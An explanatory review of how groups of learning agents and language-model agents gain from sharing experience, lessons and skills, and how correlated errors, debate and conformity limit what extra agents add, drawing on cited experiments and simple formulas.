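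Each model trained on eight questions per round in every version of the experiment. Only the share that came from other models changed.

| Own questions | Questions from others | Total reward over training | Multiple of no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | 1.68 |

An equal mixture nearly doubled the total reward. The required answer format spread to the whole group almost at once, so the researchers dropped the separate reward they had planned for using it.

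When three-quarters of the material came from others, the models' performance rose and fell as they learned quickly and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that weaker models' answers made the stronger ones worse, and that the pool deteriorated because every model drew on it heavily and contributed little. The quantities make the second explanation plausible. With an equal mixture, the other seven models supply 28 questions per round and each model takes four. With three-quarters from others, each model has two questions of its own and takes six from a pool of only 14, some of which are useless.

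A question is useless for this kind of training if all eight attempts earn the same reward, because the method learns from the differences between them. The sharing models discarded such questions from the pool, but the isolated models had to train on whatever they produced. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better selection, which a single model could also achieve by writing extra attempts and keeping the informative ones. However, the models in the equal mixture wrote attempts for only half as many questions as the isolated models, so sharing also saved them work. A single model with the same filter and the same total number of attempts would have been a fairer comparison. The total reward also combines the speed of learning with the level reached, and the group always had eight members, so this experiment can't provide a scaling exponent either.

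In a public demonstration with thousands of volunteers' machines, the same small model overtook its isolated counterpart after about 175 rounds. A slightly larger and stronger model learned equally well inside and outside the network. The machines picked shared attempts at random, without a filter, and Amico and colleagues think that better selection might let stronger models benefit too. A stronger model may also have less to learn from weaker ones.

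### How often agents need to communicate

Constant communication takes a lot of resources, so it matters how much of the speed-up remains when agents exchange results only occasionally. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, answer this for a standard problem in learning theory. Slot machines (the "bandits") have different average payouts, and k players, all playing at once, want to find the best machine, or one whose average payout is within ε of the best, with as few plays as possible. In each round of communication, every player can send one message to all the others. The speed-ups in the table omit constant and logarithmic factors.

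| Communication | Speed-up with k players |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One round, plain majority vote | 1 |
| One round, best possible method | √k |
| R rounds | ε^(2/R) × k |
| About log(1/ε) rounds | k |
| After every play | k |

A plain vote saves no time. It is reliable only if the voters already have a reasonable chance of being right, and to reach that point each of them needs about as many plays as a player working alone.

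The square-root method has each player search only some of the machines. With 3,600 players, for example, each gets a random tenth of the machines and so needs only about a tenth of the plays to search them. Each player spends half its plays finding a favorite and the other half measuring that machine's payout more precisely, then reports the machine and its payout. About 360 players have the best machine in their selection, and at least 120 of them can be expected to name it as their favorite. The group ignores any machine named by 60 players or fewer and chooses the one with the highest average payout among the rest. Hillel and colleagues proved that no single-round method can do better than √k in general, which is an exponent of 0.5.

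A few more rounds recover most of the loss. In the method that uses about log(1/ε) rounds, the players divide the plays evenly and discard the worst machines after each round, using a standard that is twice as strict each time. Ten rounds bring them within about 0.001 of the best payout, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the players are allowed only R rounds, the formula in the table gives a hundred players with ε = 0.1 a speed-up of about 10 for two rounds, 32 for four and 63 for ten.

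Even with unlimited communication, k players can learn at most k times as fast as one ideal player. If they share every result immediately, they can at best make the same decisions as that player, who would need k times as long for the same number of plays.

### A 24-fold speed-up from 16 learners

An older experiment did exceed this limit. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) trained programs at Google DeepMind to play Atari video games. Up to 16 learners ran in parallel on one computer, each in its own thread with its own copy of the game, and all updated the same weights. The researchers measured how long each of four algorithms took to reach a fixed score and averaged the speed-ups over seven games.

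| Threads | One-step Q-learning | One-step Sarsa | n-step Q-learning | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 24.1 | 22.1 | 17.2 | 12.5 |

The two one-step methods and n-step Q-learning learn to predict how much reward will follow an action. The one-step methods correct each prediction using the next reward and their prediction for the next position, so an error in one prediction can spread to others. The n-step method uses several actual rewards before it relies on a prediction. The speed-up was sub-linear for A3C, the method that made the paper famous, which learns both which actions to take and how good each position is.

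Faster computation can't explain the super-linear figures, because the one-step methods often needed less data in total when more threads took part. Mnih and colleagues believe that using several threads reduces the bias of one-step methods, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The system's design suggests a related one. A single thread trains on long runs of nearly identical frames, so its successive updates push the weights in much the same direction. Earlier systems dealt with this by storing old frames in a replay memory and drawing on them at random. Mnih and colleagues removed the replay memory because parallel threads, each at a different point in the game, provide the variety instead. Single-thread runs therefore had neither a replay memory nor other threads to vary the data.

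The figures fit this account. Adding a second thread tripled the speed of one-step Q-learning. Going from two threads to 16, an eightfold increase, raised the speed by a further factor of 8.0, which is linear growth. Nearly all the speed-up beyond linear therefore came from adding the second thread, which removed the single learner's handicap. A large speed-up can thus reflect a poor starting point. A3C had the smallest speed-up in the table but outperformed the other three methods overall.

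### Could one machine do the same?

The old objection to super-linear speed-ups, that one processor can do the work of N by running their steps in turn, also applies to learning. If N agents finish a job in time T and switching between them takes no time, one machine that runs them in turn finishes in time N × T. The speed-up over the best single-machine program is therefore at most N. A larger measured speed-up means that the group was compared with a single learner that wastes time or lacks memory.

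In the Atari experiment, 16 threads of one-step Q-learning learned 24.1 times as fast as one. A single thread that took turns at 16 copies of the game would need 16/24.1 of the time it takes with one copy, or about a third less.

Luck can produce the same illusion. In an invented example, a learner has an even chance of solving a problem in one hour and otherwise gets stuck and takes a hundred, so it needs 50.5 hours on average. Of ten such learners, at least one is almost certain to succeed in the first hour, so the group needs 1.1 hours on average, an apparent speed-up of 46. But a single learner that starts over after each failed hour needs two hours on average. Compared with that learner, the ten achieve a speed-up of 1.8.

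The argument limits what extra hardware can add, but it doesn't show that one agent is as good as many. A machine that takes turns at being N agents still runs N agents with separate histories. One computer could run all 28 MOSAIC agents in turn and reach the same reward of 26.0, but it would need about 28 times the computing time. The isolated agents wouldn't reach that reward however long they trained. A lack of good starting points holds them back, so a group that shares can gain more than a factor of N over agents that don't.

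The argument fails when the single machine can't do what the group does. The machine must have room for the state of every agent. Otherwise it loses time moving data in and out, as in the fast-memory case that Hamann and Reina describe. It also needs access to the same experience. Learners in fifty cities can observe fifty local outbreaks of a disease in the same week, and a single learner can't go back to the ones it missed.

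Experience can also go out of date. Suppose delivery times change so quickly that a record is worthless after a day, and each agent makes ten trips a day on the same route, with a noise variance of 1. A hundred agents pooling their records always have a thousand fresh ones and a squared error of 0.001. A lone agent never gets below 0.1, so it never reaches 0.001, and the speed-up from pooling is infinite. But the squared error is a hundred times smaller with a hundred agents, which is exactly linear.

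## Do language-model agents improve by sharing lessons and skills?

People who build agents on a commercial language model usually can't retrain it, so they store what an agent learns as text or code outside the model's weights. A stored lesson helps another agent only if it is correct, comes up when the agent needs it and changes what the agent does.

### From one agent's mistake to another agent's skill

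*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically passes lessons between users' agents. Each user has a separate agent, and all the agents share one library of skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. In one example, a user asks an agent to list the outstanding tasks in recent Slack messages. The agent reads every message in full and finds the right port for the messaging service only by trial and error.

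SkillClaw records the whole session, including each tool call and error message. The final answer alone would be of little use, because it doesn't show errors such as a wrong port number. SkillClaw then groups the sessions by the skills they used. When only some of the agents that followed a skill succeed, comparing their sessions suggests which instructions need work. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the users' tasks also differed.

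Each night, another language-model agent reads the sessions for a skill and decides whether to edit the skill, write a new one or change nothing. It is instructed to preserve whatever the successful sessions relied on and not to blame the skill for an agent's carelessness. For example, if the skill already gave the right port and the agent guessed a different one, the skill should stay as it is. For the Slack task, the revised skill states the correct port and tells agents to scan previews first and open only the messages that look relevant.

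The old and new versions then do the same tasks, taken from the day's work, on users' idle machines. A language model compares the results, and users get the new version the next morning only if it did better. This check depends on that model's judgment.

*Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is designed to carry lessons from one kind of task to another. A language model rewrites the log of a finished task as a general entry in a shared store, with the type of problem, the steps that solved it and sometimes the mistakes to avoid. Agents search the store twice. Before the work starts, a "student" agent looks for entries that suggest an overall plan. After the first attempt, a "teacher" agent reviews the steps and looks for entries about similar errors, and the working agent tries again. In one example, an agent had to measure the distance between two atoms listed in a protein file. It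 used the first two atoms in the file, which belonged to the solvent, and answered 0.961 ångströms. With lessons from the store, it skipped the solvent, checked the result against known bond lengths and answered 1.456 ångströms.

### Agreement and contradiction

When several agents write to the same store, it fills up with different versions of the same lesson. In the Minecraft groups of *OpenKAGE*, a merging agent combines duplicates among the new lessons every two days. If several agents reached a conclusion independently, the merging agent notes this in the entry, but it doesn't count the confirmations. It also includes claims that only one agent has made, so that later experience can confirm them.

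When two lessons conflict, the merging agent first considers whether both could be right under different conditions. For example, a method may work by day and fail at night, in which case the merged entry includes those conditions. If one lesson is wrong, the merging agent corrects it. The store can also record what the agents used to believe and how they discovered the mistake.

Agreement between these agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all run on the same language model and consult the same store. One agent may have learned the lesson from another before "confirming" it.

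Agents share each skill unchanged, because a skill is program code and rewording could break it. Only the agent that wrote a skill may revise or retire it. Each night, that agent reviews the skill's successes and failures across all agents' calls, along with up to ten error messages. A call counts as a success if the program finishes without an error, even if it digs in the wrong place.

*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) never overwrites a lesson. It stores a new observation on an old subject as a second version, next to the first. This protects a correct old lesson from a mistaken new one, but every later agent has to sort out the contradictions, and the store can only grow.

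### Finding the right lesson

By day 30, an agent in an *OpenKAGE* group of three can call about 132 skills, about 44 of which it wrote itself. The skills' code takes up no room in the agent's context window, because the system loads it directly into the environment where the agent's programs run. But an agent can only call a skill it knows about, and its context lists only the 20 skills with the most successful calls, plus any that a search matches to its current goal. Those 20 are 15% of this library. If a hundred agents wrote 44 skills each, the top 20 would be less than half a percent of the library, and the benefit of the other skills would depend almost entirely on the search.

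Ranking skills by their number of successes favors those that are old and often needed. The search for written lessons has a similar bias. It follows links between entries and gives more weight to entries that agents have retrieved before. An entry retrieved ten times gets twice the weight of an equally relevant new one, whether or not it helped.

Agents in OpenKAGE used other agents' skills about as readily as their own. Between 62% and 65% of skill calls were to a skill written by another agent, which is close to the two-thirds of the library that the other two agents wrote.

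An agent can also fail to use a good lesson because its context window is too full. Xie gave his agents a research-level problem in graph theory. In 6 of 18 runs, the agent used up its context on mathematical reasoning before writing any code, and in one of these it had more than 45 stored lessons available.

### Do the lessons help?

Ma and colleagues tested SkillClaw with eight simulated users over six days. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model did the users' tasks, edited the skills and judged the edits. The table lists gains that followed a night with a new or revised skill separately from those that followed a night without one.

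| Type of task | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain after a night with new skill text | Gain after a night without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | 0 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 7.27 | 4.55 |
| Creative work | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | 0 |
| Safety | 24.00% | 32.00% | 0 | 8.00 |

Ma and colleagues describe search as improving in stages, from basic file checks to better planning. But the library didn't change on the night before the second stage. The same skills scored higher on a retest, and so did the safety skills. Chance is the simplest explanation for both gains. The table also lists the best score so far, so chance variation between retests can raise a listed score but not lower it.

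The other three gains each came from a single skill accepted on the first night. Two of these skills are very simple. One is to make sure that a file exists before reading it, and the other is to check the working folder before starting a creative task. One user's agent could probably have discovered either. We can't tell from the experiment, because it compares the eight users only with their own first day and doesn't include a comparison with one user whose agent had the same nightly revision.

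In a smaller test, lessons helped most when they gave agents specific details about their environment. After one round of revision, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agents had lacked details such as where to save it. The score for picking out deadlines, which requires more judgment, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

For Agent KB, Tang and colleagues built a knowledge store from about 7,500 tasks in four data sets and tested it on GAIA, a separate set of 165 questions for general-purpose assistants. With the store, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 61.2% of the questions correctly, up from 55.2%, a gain of ten questions. The agent with the store also revised its first attempt, so some of this gain may come from the second attempt.

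The larger gain Tang and colleagues report, 18.8 percentage points, comes from comparing one attempt without the store to the best of three attempts with it. When both versions get three attempts, the rate rises from 68.5% to 73.9%, or nine questions. The version with the store also had fixes to the format of its answers, which may account for part of this gain. Tang and colleagues call the teacher's corrections the most critical part of the system because removing them lowered the score on the 26 hardest questions by 3.85 points, but that is a difference of one question. The store also helped with software repairs, where the success rate of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23% to 31.7%.

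Xie's experiment gives clearer evidence that lessons can save work. A team of two agents had to list every desktop graphics card that NVIDIA released between 1990 and 2024. One agent collected the data, and the other estimated how many products there were and decided when to stop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the task six times and built up 54 lessons, such as which website blocks automated access. Xie then gave these lessons to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6.

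| Averages over six runs | Opus | Sonnet without lessons | Sonnet with Opus's lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.7% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Rounds of work | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Cost | $5.05 | $9.40 | $5.13 |

The savings are convincing because they have an obvious cause. Sonnet on its own spent several rounds repairing errors caused by Wikipedia's inconsistent tables. With the lessons, it started from a prepared list and searched only for the missing products.

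The coverage figures are less reliable, because each team measured itself against its own estimate of the total. Sonnet's estimates ranged from 320 to 411 products without lessons and from 266 to 359 with them, and a shorter list is easier to complete. Xie also emphasizes that three runs with lessons all arrived at exactly 266, and calls them independent. But in the last of these runs, the agent justified its figure by citing earlier runs' entries in the store, so the runs agreed partly because of copying.

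The lessons were most useful to an agent with more room to improve. Opus itself gained little from its growing store of lessons. It reached full coverage in four rounds on its first run, with no lessons, and did the same on its sixth run with 46, at a somewhat lower cost.

### Sharing compared with private memory

*OpenKAGE* isolates the effect of sharing by including control agents that have the same kind of memory but keep it private. The table shows the results after 30 game days for ten groups of three agents in each version.

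| Version | Deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents that obtained obsidian | Agents that reached the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Private memory only | 17.4 | 21 of 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared lessons, not merged | 17.6 | 14 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared lessons, merged | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 | 4 |

Most of the improvement in survival came from private memory, which prevented 10.5 deaths per agent, while sharing prevented another 1.2. Sharing seems to matter more for the hardest goals. To obtain obsidian, an agent has to make a diamond pickaxe and an iron bucket, find lava and pour water over it. Six agents obtained it with sharing and two without. But the six came from only four of the ten groups, so a little luck in one or two groups could explain much of the difference. The researchers say that ten runs per version are too few to show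 which component the deep milestones depend on.

Passing on lessons without merging them may have been worse than not sharing. One suggested explanation is that a recurring failure then appears as several similar entries, which leave little room for the rule that would prevent it. Good instructions weren't always enough. Two of these agents followed the complete procedure for making obsidian for days and still failed.

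The store also helped agents that run on a different model. New groups using GLM-5.3-Flash, a weak model for this game, started with the store of a group that had used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Seven of their nine agents found diamonds, with an average of 19.7 deaths per agent, compared with three of nine and 25.7 deaths for agents that started with an empty store.

### Merging what five clients learned

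*EvolveNet* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shares changes to the agent's harness, the program that surrounds a language model and controls what it reads, which tools it uses and how it recovers from errors. Several clients start from the same harness, and each improves its copy on its own tasks. A language model on a central server then compares the copies and merges their changes. It adopts generally useful changes for everyone and makes specialized ones conditional, so that a rule for one database applies only when the agent is using that database. If the merged harness does at least as well as the old one on a validation set, all clients receive it and start the next round from it.

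After three rounds, Nie and colleagues tested the result on new tasks. The main alternative was to pick the best client's program after each round and give it to every client.

| Test | Tasks | Original program | Best client's program | Merged program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (database queries) | 150 | 57.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 200 | 55.5% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 30 | 33.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
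| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 40 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| ClawEval (agent workflows) | 30 | 65.8% | 70.6% | 74.1% |

Merging did best every time, but by very different margins. On BIRD it solved two more tasks than the best client's program. On DS-1000 it solved 18 more, though this was partly luck. The server accepts a merged program that ties with the old one on the validation set. Nie and colleagues calculated that if the server had rejected ties, the DS-1000 result would have been 61.5%, only slightly better than the best client's program.

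They also counted how many of the clients' separate improvements survived the merge. Each of the five DS-1000 clients worked with a different software library. On the test tasks, the researchers noted which ones each client's program newly solved, compared with the program all of them had started from that round. The clients' gains covered 20 distinct tasks:

- Only the Pandas client solved nine of them.
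- Only the Sklearn client solved six.
- Only the Matplotlib client solved two.
- Three remain outside these groups.

The Pandas client therefore solved at most 9 + 3 = 12 of the 20 tasks, and no other client could have solved more. The merged program solved 18, at least 1.5 times as many as any single client. So the clients had learned different things, and the merge kept most of what they learned.

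We can't infer from the count how the gain grows with the number of clients, because the answer depends on the order in which they join. If the Pandas client joins first, the total starts at 9 to 12 tasks and reaches 17 to 20 with Sklearn and Matplotlib, so growth is sub-linear. If Matplotlib joins first, the total starts at 2 to 5, rises to 8 to 11 with Sklearn and reaches 17 to 20 with Pandas, which looks super-linear. In either case, the other two clients, Numpy and Scipy, added at most three tasks between them. Averaged over every possible order, a count of distinct tasks can't grow faster than the number of clients, because each task counts only once however many clients solve it.

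Faster growth would have to come from tasks that no client could solve alone. The merged program solved two such tasks, which are the only sign in this count that the clients' knowledge combined into something new.

### Does a larger pool help more?

SkillClaw always had eight users, Forage V2 had a single team, and the Agent KB results above compare a full store with no store. These comparisons don't vary the number of contributing agents, so they can't give a scaling exponent.

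The main experiments in *OpenKAGE* used groups of three. The library available to each agent was about three times the size of what it wrote itself, which is linear growth, but this counts near-duplicates as separate skills. *OpenKAGE* also tested larger groups with the weak GLM model, starting from empty stores. None of these groups obtained obsidian within 30 days. In groups of three that inherited the DeepSeek store, one agent out of nine did. A scaling exponent can't be estimated from zero successes, but for this goal, inheriting a month of experience seems to have helped more than adding agents.

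Nie and colleagues varied the number of clients on BIRD. The original program solved 86 of the 150 test tasks.

| Clients | Tasks solved | Gain over the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 18 |
| 5 | 106 | 20 |
| 7 | 105 | 19 |

The gain barely grew from two clients to seven, with an exponent of about 0.04. Super-linear growth was hard to achieve in this test because all versions divided up the same training tasks. Seven clients did three and a half times as much searching as two, but they had no more experience to learn from. Seven users who each brought new kinds of tasks might have increased the gain more.

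Using five clients also gave less than a fivefold speed-up. Their searches ran 3.96 times as fast in parallel as they would have one after another, but the speed-up was only 1.81 times with merging and validation included. A single search over all the training tasks, without separate clients, solved 103 test tasks in 1,693 seconds, while five clients solved 106 in 6,110 seconds.

The effect of a larger pool also depends on what the group is trying to produce. In *SwarmWorld*'s societies of 200 agents, sharing favored a broad stock of technology, but isolated search found the better single object. Pal, Wang and Buehler call this a "bounded form of swarm advantage". Because the comparison was made at one group size, it doesn't give a scaling exponent either.

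Studies of how a single agent improves with experience offer an indirect estimate. The S-shaped curve that Zarov and colleagues fitted to long engineering tasks relates an agent's score to the time it has worked. Suppose, as an inference that none of these studies tested, that pooling the experience of N agents is as good as giving one agent N times as much. The score is then

S(N) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / (N × t))^β)

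where t is the experience of each agent. The table assumes that one agent alone reaches 10% of the maximum score, and uses two invented values of β.

| Agents pooling experience | Score if β = 1 | Score if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 10 | 53% | 92% |
| 100 | 92% | 99.9% |

At any point on the curve, the scaling exponent is β × (1 − S/S_max). If β is 1 or less, growth is always sub-linear. If β is 2, growth is super-linear until the score reaches half the maximum, and sub-linear after that. Pooling could therefore produce a short period of super-linear improvement on tasks where an agent makes slow progress at first and then improves quickly. A lone agent that kept working would go through the same period N times more slowly. Real groups should do worse than the table suggests, because their experiences overlap and no agent can read everything in the store.

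## How far do shared errors limit what extra agents add?

Treating the experience of N agents as N times the experience of one assumes that their mistakes are independent. If every agent misreads a certain kind of question in the same way, a hundred agents will give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like evidence that it is right.

The classic argument for trusting a large group is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, each voter chooses between two answers and is right with the same probability p, and the voters' errors are independent. If p is above one half, the chance that a majority vote is right approaches 100% as voters are added. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. If p is below one half, adding voters makes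 the majority less reliable. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

In this theorem, the group's advantage over a single voter depends mostly on the voters being independent. If 100 of the 101 voters copy the first, the group is right 60% of the time, the same as one voter alone.

### Counting independent agents

Real agents fall somewhere between independence and copying. To see what that costs, score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so that one agent's score has a variance of p(1 − p). Let ρ be the error correlation, meaning the correlation between the scores of any two agents. The sum of N scores contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p) each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of agents that are right:

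V = p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For independent agents, this is p(1 − p)/N. The effective number of agents, N_eff, is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance V:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Leslie Kish introduced this correction in the 1960s for surveys in which neighbors tend to give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. The table assumes that each agent is right 60% of the time, and its last column estimates the accuracy of a majority vote using the paper's bell-curve approximation.

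| Error correlation ρ | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | Ceiling | Majority of 100 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none | 98% |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 64% |

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with ρ in place of the share of work that cannot run in parallel. However many agents join, they never count as more than 1/ρ independent agents. When ρ is 0.3, the first ten agents count as 2.7 independent ones, and the next ninety add about half of one more. Likewise, if ten such agents confirm a lesson in a shared store, their confirmations count as fewer than three independent ones.

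N_eff measures how much the vote varies, which doesn't determine how often the vote is right. Suppose that all the agents are always wrong on 20% of questions, and that each is independently right 75% of the time on the rest. Each agent is then right 60% of the time overall, and ρ is 0.375. A majority vote of a large group approaches 80% accuracy, because voting removes nearly all the effect of the independent errors and leaves only the shared ones. The bell-curve approximation wrongly predicts a limit of 63%. More generally, the accuracy of a majority vote between two answers can approach only the share of questions on which a single agent is right more often than wrong. A reliable test of answers would help on questions that some agents get right, since one correct answer is then enough, but it wouldn't help on questions that every agent gets wrong.

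The effective number of agents can exceed N only if their errors are negatively correlated, so that one agent tends to be right where another is wrong. Suppose ten agents each fail on a different tenth of the questions. Exactly one agent is then wrong on each question, so the majority is always right. The correlation between any two agents' errors is −1/9, and V is zero, so N_eff is infinite.

Ten equally correlated agents can't go lower than that, because a variance can't be negative. For N agents, ρ can't fall below −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 agents and −0.0001 for 10,000. A very small negative correlation would be enough for super-linear growth in a large group. For example, 100 agents count as 198 at ρ = −0.005, but as only 67 at ρ = +0.005. Super-linear growth would thus require removing almost all the error the agents share, which is unlikely unless somebody deliberately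 chooses agents that cover one another's weaknesses.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

An easy way to try to keep errors independent is to use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the available models are. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

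When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

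Random choice sets too low a baseline for agreement, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. If one wrong option attracts 60% of all errors, another 30% and a third 10%, two independent guessers who are both wrong will agree 46% of the time. Some of the shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key, where accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The figures also aren't values of ρ, because they leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question.

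A smaller test comes closer to measuring ρ. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted their own ratings to get each model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If ρ were 0.65, any number of models would count as at most about 1.5 independent models. The true correlation is probably lower, because any quirk in the human ratings enters every model's error and makes the models look more alike.

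Correlation in the same ratings reduces a group's coverage. In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected with only five or six independent firms. Some of the models' agreement isn't error, since some applicants really do fit the job badly.

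Raw agreement can mislead in another way, because two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models "agree" on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, k is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, k equals the error correlation ρ. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

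They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. This is a problem for collective learning because better agents make fewer mistakes, but other agents are less likely to catch the ones that remain.

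### Where the correlation comes from

A common base model is the most obvious source of shared errors. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Copies of a single model are even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran 30 copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on hard multiple-choice questions. Before the copies communicated, the correlation between their right and wrong answers was 0.96, so the 30 copies counted as about one independent agent. Part of that correlation arises because some questions are easy or hard for every copy.

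Much of the similarity between the mistakes of different companies' models probably comes from training on a lot of the same public text. Goel and colleagues found signs that even Mamba, an architecture that works quite differently from the usual one, may not make a model's mistakes more distinctive. The trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly.

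A common prompt can also steer agents towards one approach, though rewording it alone had modest effects in the experiments on diversity below. The last source is conversation, which can make agents agree even if they started with different answers.

### What happens when thirty agents debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna separated the effect of conversation from that of thinking again. Each agent in a team of up to 30 answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice, and the most common answer counted as the team's. In the debate version, agents read all their colleagues' answers and reasoning before each revision. In the self-correction version, each agent saw only its own earlier answer, presented as if a colleague had written it. In the placebo version, agents read colleagues' answers to unrelated questions.

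To measure how many agents a team was really worth, they mainly used the spread of its final answers. If H is the entropy of the answers in bits, N_eff is 2^H. Thirty agents that all give the same answer count as 1, and thirty that split evenly between two answers count as 2. The researchers then fitted the share of the team that was effective, R(N) = N_eff/N, with a two-parameter law:

R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−b))

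This is Kish's formula with ρ = cN^(−b). The parameter c sets the strength of the correlation, and the regime exponent b sets how quickly it weakens as the team grows. (The name of the paper refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them pull.)

| Regime exponent b | Effective number in a large team | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/c | stops at a ceiling |
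| between 0 and 1 | N^b / c | sub-linear |
| 1 or more | proportional to N | linear |

The 44 fitted configurations combined different models, tests and versions. Of these, 36 stopped at a ceiling, 8 grew sub-linearly and none grew linearly. Every team that debated had a ceiling. The table gives the results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects (MMLU-Hard), arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

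| Test | One agent right | Team right, debate | Team right, self-correction | N_eff, debate | N_eff, self-correction | N_eff, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 26.4% | 28.2% | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |
| GPQA | 30.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |

Debate was no more accurate than self-correction, so the large improvement in arithmetic came from answering again. The prompt may explain some of that improvement, because agents had to state their answer before their reasoning, and a second round let them correct an answer they had given too soon.

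Growth was sub-linear without a ceiling only on the arithmetic problems, and only when agents didn't read one another's work on the same problem. With self-correction, the fit gives c = 0.34 and b = 0.25. If that fit held beyond the 30 agents tested, a team of 300 would count as about 12, so ten times as many agents would count for roughly twice as much.

Even this growth overstates what extra agents add, because different wrong answers aren't independent evidence. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how strongly agents correlated in whether they answered correctly. For self-correction on the arithmetic problems, the correlation was 0.69, which makes 30 agents equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, compared with 6.1 when measured by the spread of answers. In a pilot test on 30 programming problems, ten agents that revised their own code produced the equivalent of 3.7 different programs, but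 they counted as 1.2 agents when judged by which tests the programs passed. Some of this agreement was desirable, because many of the programs were correct.

The spread of answers has the opposite fault on multiple-choice tests, because with four options N_eff can't exceed 4, however independent the agents are, and a team that is always right counts as 1. A ceiling was therefore certain on those tests. The measured ceilings were mostly well below 2, but this is informative only alongside the correlation between right and wrong scores, which was 0.91 or higher after debate on all three tests.

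### How agents come to agree

The debating agents learned from one another. On the arithmetic problems, in teams of ten, 8.8% of agents' answers changed from wrong to right and only 0.5% from right to wrong. Agents in the minority usually followed a correct majority, but many also followed a wrong one. On MMLU-Hard, wrong agents facing a correct majority switched 89% of the time, and correct agents facing a wrong majority gave up their answers 60% of the time. On arithmetic, where a sound calculation is easier to recognize, correct agents facing a wrong majority gave up their answers 24% of the time.

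Conformity makes the remaining errors harder to notice for anyone who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability. After debate on the science questions, all 30 agents gave the same wrong answer 48% of the time, compared with 11% in the placebo version.

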